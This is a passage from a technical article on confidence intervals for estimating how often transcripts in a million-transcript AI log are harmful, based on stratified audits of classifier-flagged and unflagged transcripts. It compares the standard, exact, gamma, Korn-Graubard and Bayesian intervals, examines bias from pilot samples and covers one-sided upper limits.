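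Over all possible samples, the standard interval contains the true prevalence only about 85% of the time, and nearly all the intervals that miss it are too low. The design is still unbiased, because audits that find three or four harmful unflagged transcripts overestimate the prevalence, which balances the underestimates from other audits. But an auditor who has drawn only one sample cannot tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

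The rule of three gives a quick upper limit for a stratum with no harmful labels. If the true rate in the stratum is q, the chance of finding nothing in n labels is about e^(−nq), which falls to 5% when nq is 3. The 95% upper limit is 3/n, or 0.036% for 8,384 labels. At that limit, the unflagged stratum would contain about 350 harmful transcripts; it actually contains 200. Adding the limit to the flagged stratum's estimate gives an overall upper limit of about 0.115%, so the range no longer excludes the true rate.

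This upper limit has a 5% chance of being too low. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which raises the 3 to 3.7. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* uses the two-sided version for trials with no treatment failures, and warns against the normal approximation when failures are absent or very rare.

Pinterest publishes standard intervals, but Dobi and colleagues also describe a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the day's sample, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate each time. This helps when the day's sample contains a few violations with large weights, but it does not solve the problem, because it cannot draw a violation that the original sample missed.

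### Intervals for small weighted counts

For a simple random sample, the usual method for small counts is the exact binomial interval of Clopper and Pearson. Its upper limit is the prevalence at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding the observed number of harmful transcripts or fewer, and its lower limit is the prevalence at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding that number or more. If a sample of 10,000 transcripts contains ten harmful ones, the 95% interval runs from 0.048% to 0.184%.

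An auditor with two strata can calculate exact limits for each and combine them. Adding the two upper limits is too cautious, because both strata are unlikely to be underestimated that badly in the same sample. *MOVER confidence intervals for a difference or ratio effect parameter* (2021) corrects for this by calculating each stratum's limits at a lower confidence level before adding them. Another way is to combine the distances from the estimates to the limits as one would combine standard errors, by squaring, adding and taking the square root. If the auditor finds 129 harmful flagged transcripts and no unflagged ones, the flagged stratum contributes 0.080% to the prevalence, with an upper limit of 0.094%. The unflagged stratum contributes zero, with an upper limit of 0.044%. The combined upper limit is

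0.080 + √(0.014² + 0.044²) = 0.126%.

Fay and Feuer's gamma method works directly on the weighted counts. They developed it for age-adjusted death rates, which are also sums of small counts with unequal weights. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, explain that the upper limit allows for one more death in the group with the largest weight. In an audit, this adds one imaginary harmful transcript to the stratum with the largest sampling weight.

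Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, give the formulas for stratified samples. Let a_h be the sampling weight in stratum h and x_h the number of harmful transcripts found there. The estimated number of harmful transcripts in the log, y, and its estimated variance, v, are

y = Σ a_h x_h and v = Σ a_h² x_h.

Both limits come from gamma distributions, which are skewed distributions for positive quantities. The lower limit is the 2.5% point of the gamma distribution with mean y and variance v. The upper limit is the 97.5% point of the gamma distribution with mean y + a_max and variance v + a_max², where a_max is the largest weight.

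When the audit finds 129 harmful flagged transcripts and no unflagged ones, y is 129 × 6.19, or 798, and v is 129 × 6.19², or 4,940. The lower limit is 666 transcripts. For the upper limit, the imaginary transcript raises the mean to 916 and the variance to about 18,900, so the limit is 1,205 transcripts. The interval for the prevalence is 0.067% to 0.120%.

The Korn–Graubard interval, from *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998), applies the exact binomial formula to an effective sample size calculated from the estimated variance. This estimate can be far too small. In the same audit, the unflagged stratum again adds nothing to the estimated variance, and the effective sample size is 161,000, sixteen times the number of labels the auditor collected. The upper limit is 0.095%, still below the true rate.

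*Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) compares eight intervals and similarly concludes that those which work well for simple random samples fail in complex surveys mainly because the effective sample size is uncertain. It recommends estimating that size with a statistical model and then using the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. Its simulations exclude samples with an estimated variance of zero, but the danger in an audit is an estimated variance of zero in only one stratum, because software then gives no warning.

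A Bayesian interval avoids the problem if the auditor gives each stratum its own prior, an assumed distribution for the rate before any labelling. The Jeffreys prior is equivalent to adding half a harmful and half a harmless label to each stratum. For the audit that found no harmful unflagged transcripts, it gives an interval from 0.069% to 0.112%. A uniform prior, which adds one label of each kind, raises the upper limit to 0.126% because the stratum provides so little evidence. Labels from earlier audits would make a better prior than either of these, provided the classifier still misses about the same share of harm.

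The table compares the intervals for an audit with no harmful unflagged transcripts and for a more typical one with two. Both audits contain 129 harmful flagged transcripts. The last column gives approximate coverage over all possible samples from this log.

| Interval | None found unflagged | Two found unflagged | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.067–0.093% | 0.068–0.139% | 85% |
| Korn–Graubard | 0.067–0.095% | 0.071–0.146% | 86% |
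| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior in each stratum | 0.069–0.112% | 0.080–0.157% | 96% |
| Exact limits, combined | 0.067–0.126% | 0.079–0.167% | 98% |
| Gamma | 0.067–0.120% | 0.071–0.161% | 99% |

Stratification still helps when the auditor uses a reliable interval, but by less than a comparison of variances would predict. The gamma interval from the stratified sample is 0.083 percentage points wide on average, compared with 0.134 for the exact interval from a simple random sample of 10,000. A simple random sample would need about 2.6 times as many labels to produce an exact interval as narrow as the gamma interval, while the variances predict 3.5 times as many.

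### Evidence for the gamma interval

Other simulations also support using the gamma method when reliability matters most. Bayer and colleagues simulated surveys with 50 strata of 200 people each. The gamma interval's coverage was at least 95% in every scenario. The Korn–Graubard interval's coverage fell below 60% when the weights varied extremely and a rare disease was concentrated in the strata with the largest weights.

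*Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) tested three confidence intervals for the rates of driving events. For rare events, the standard interval's upper limit was often too low, and both limits of the bootstrap interval were unreliable. Only the gamma interval was reliable in every scenario.

Nobody has proved that the gamma interval always reaches its stated coverage, but Talih and colleagues report that every simulation so far supports this conjecture. They also tested three narrower variants on American county death rates, and the coverage of each sometimes fell below 95% when deaths were few and the weights very unequal. One variant, by Fay and Kim, averages the gamma distributions with and without the imaginary extra case. In the example, it would lower the upper limit from 0.120% to 0.115%.

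The drawback of gamma intervals is that they can be wide. In Bayer and colleagues' simulations with very unequal weights, they were often two or three times as wide as the alternatives. Bayer and colleagues also reanalysed a survey of coronavirus antibodies, in which the estimated prevalence among 1,281 Hispanic participants was 6.1%. An interval based on Korn and Graubard's method ran from 2.4% to 11.8%, and one based on the gamma method ran from 2.4% to 20.0%. They thought the narrower interval might be reasonable there. An auditor could replay the planned design on a labelled dataset to see whether a narrower interval is safe.

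Requiring a minimum total number of harmful transcripts is a poor substitute for using a suitable confidence interval. The US National Center for Health Statistics, for example, has treated death rates based on fewer than 20 deaths as unreliable. An audit that found 131 harmful transcripts would meet that threshold even if only two came from the stratum that contributes most of the variance, so the auditor should report the count in each stratum.

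All these intervals also assume that reviewers make no mistakes. When Bayer and colleagues simulated a test with false positives, an interval calculated without accounting for them almost never contained the true prevalence.

### Intervals after a pilot

The standard interval is even less reliable when it uses labels that also helped determine how many more to collect. Liu and colleagues measured this in their pilot experiment on the 19 question-answering systems, pooling all the labels for the final estimate. The table gives the range of coverage across the 19 systems for nominal 95% intervals.

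| How the remaining labels were allocated | Coverage |
|---|---|
| By scores alone, fixed in advance | 93.75–95.08% |
| Half by the pilot, half in proportion to stratum size | 92.17–94.02% |
| Half by the pilot, half by scores | 88.09–93.54% |
| By the pilot alone | 75.24–91.22% |

To find out why coverage was low, Liu and colleagues took the intervals from the allocation based on the pilot alone and corrected one fault at a time. Replacing each interval's estimated variance with the variance calculated from all the hidden labels raised coverage to 86.76–95.06%, so much of the problem was that the intervals were too narrow. Also subtracting the bias from pooling the pilot labels raised it to 94.74–95.24%.

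Intervals can still cover the true value too rarely after the bias is removed. One of Liu and colleagues' two unbiased ways of weighting the pilot labels also had an unbiased variance estimate, but its intervals covered the true value only 84.97–92.99% of the time. Most samples gave variance estimates that were too small and a few gave very large ones, so the median estimate was only 55–75% of the true variance, depending on the system. The same problem occurs in the million-transcript log, even without a pilot. An audit that finds no harmful transcripts in its unflagged sample estimates the variance at about one sixth of its true value.

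An allocation fixed in advance avoids the bias. If the auditor needs a new pilot, it is safest to use its labels only to set the allocation and to base the estimate on labels collected afterwards. Setting aside a fifth of the labels for the pilot raises the variance by about 25% for the same allocation. Liu and colleagues' other unbiased method reduced this increase to 19% by counting the pilot items as labelled and using the later sample to estimate only the items outside the pilot. However, their pilot covered 5% of the items. In a log of millions, a pilot would cover a much smaller share, and the saving would be negligible.

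The minimum number of labels per stratum also affects how accurate the intervals are. Liu and colleagues required at least two, which is enough to calculate a variance but not to estimate it reliably. With 100 labels and a fixed, score-based allocation, the standard interval for one system contained the true value only 85.53% of the time. They suggest merging sparse strata or giving them more labels, then checking the coverage again.

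When harm is rare, the auditor can use the rule of three to set the minimum number of labels per stratum. If the unflagged stratum receives 1,000 labels and none are harmful, it could still add up to 0.30 percentage points to the prevalence estimate, three times the log's true prevalence. With 5,000 labels, it could add up to 0.06 points. The auditor would need about 14,850 labels in the unflagged stratum to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful transcript in this log's unflagged portion. Even with a minimum quota, a stratum with few or no harmful labels needs a confidence interval suited to small counts.

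### Showing that prevalence is below a limit

Sometimes an auditor only has to show that prevalence is below some threshold, such as 0.2%. The auditor can then calculate a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit and claim that prevalence is below 0.2% if the limit is. When the true prevalence is 0.2% or more, this method leads to a false claim at most 5% of the time.

The standard method does not provide this guarantee. If exactly 0.1% of the transcripts in the million-transcript log were harmful, an auditor using this method would wrongly conclude about 17% of the time that prevalence was below 0.1%. Nearly all of these errors would come from samples with no harmful unflagged transcripts.

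In *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, Liu and Kott (2009) tested one-sided limits for stratified samples. When a rare outcome was concentrated in the less heavily sampled strata, coverage could fall to 87.8% even for the exact binomial limit adjusted for the effective sample size. Several methods were conservative when the outcome was most common in the most heavily sampled stratum, as in a harm audit. But the sampling rates in the study differed by a factor of only three, compared with 19 in this log. Liu and Kott advise against widely varying sampling rates when the aim is a one-sided limit for a small proportion.

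With reliable methods, stratification can still make it easier to show that prevalence is below a given value. The next table gives the chance that 10,000 labels are enough to show this when the true prevalence is 0.1%. It uses the exact limit for the simple random sample and the gamma limit for the optimal design.

| Limit | Simple random sample | Optimal allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20% | 79% | 98% |
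| 0.15% | 33% | 58% |
| 0.12% | 13% | 14% |

The advantage is large when the limit is twice the true prevalence but almost disappears when the two are close. At 0.12%, the stratified audit succeeds almost exclusively when it finds no harmful transcripts among the unflagged ones it samples.

The ranking can reverse when the log contains hardly any harm. If an audit finds no harmful transcripts at all, the gamma upper limit on their number is three times the largest sampling weight. Liu and Kott recommend the same value as a floor, below which no upper limit should fall. The allocations considered earlier give these floors:

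| Allocation of 10,000 labels | Largest sampling weight | Lowest possible upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 100 | 0.030% |
| Optimal for 0.1% prevalence | 118 | 0.035% |
| Equal | 198 | 0.059% |
| Mostly flagged | 990 | 0.30% |

Suppose the log contains only 20 harmful transcripts, 16 of them flagged. A simple random sample has an 82% chance of finding none of them, in which case its upper limit is 0.030%. The design optimized for 0.1% prevalence would probably find two or three of the flagged harmful transcripts, and with three its upper limit would be about 0.037%. An auditor who expects almost no harm, and has no earlier evidence about what the classifier misses, should therefore use a simple random sample or proportional allocation. The design that puts 9,000 of its labels in the flagged stratum could not show that prevalence is below 0.2%, even if the log contained no harmful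 transcripts.
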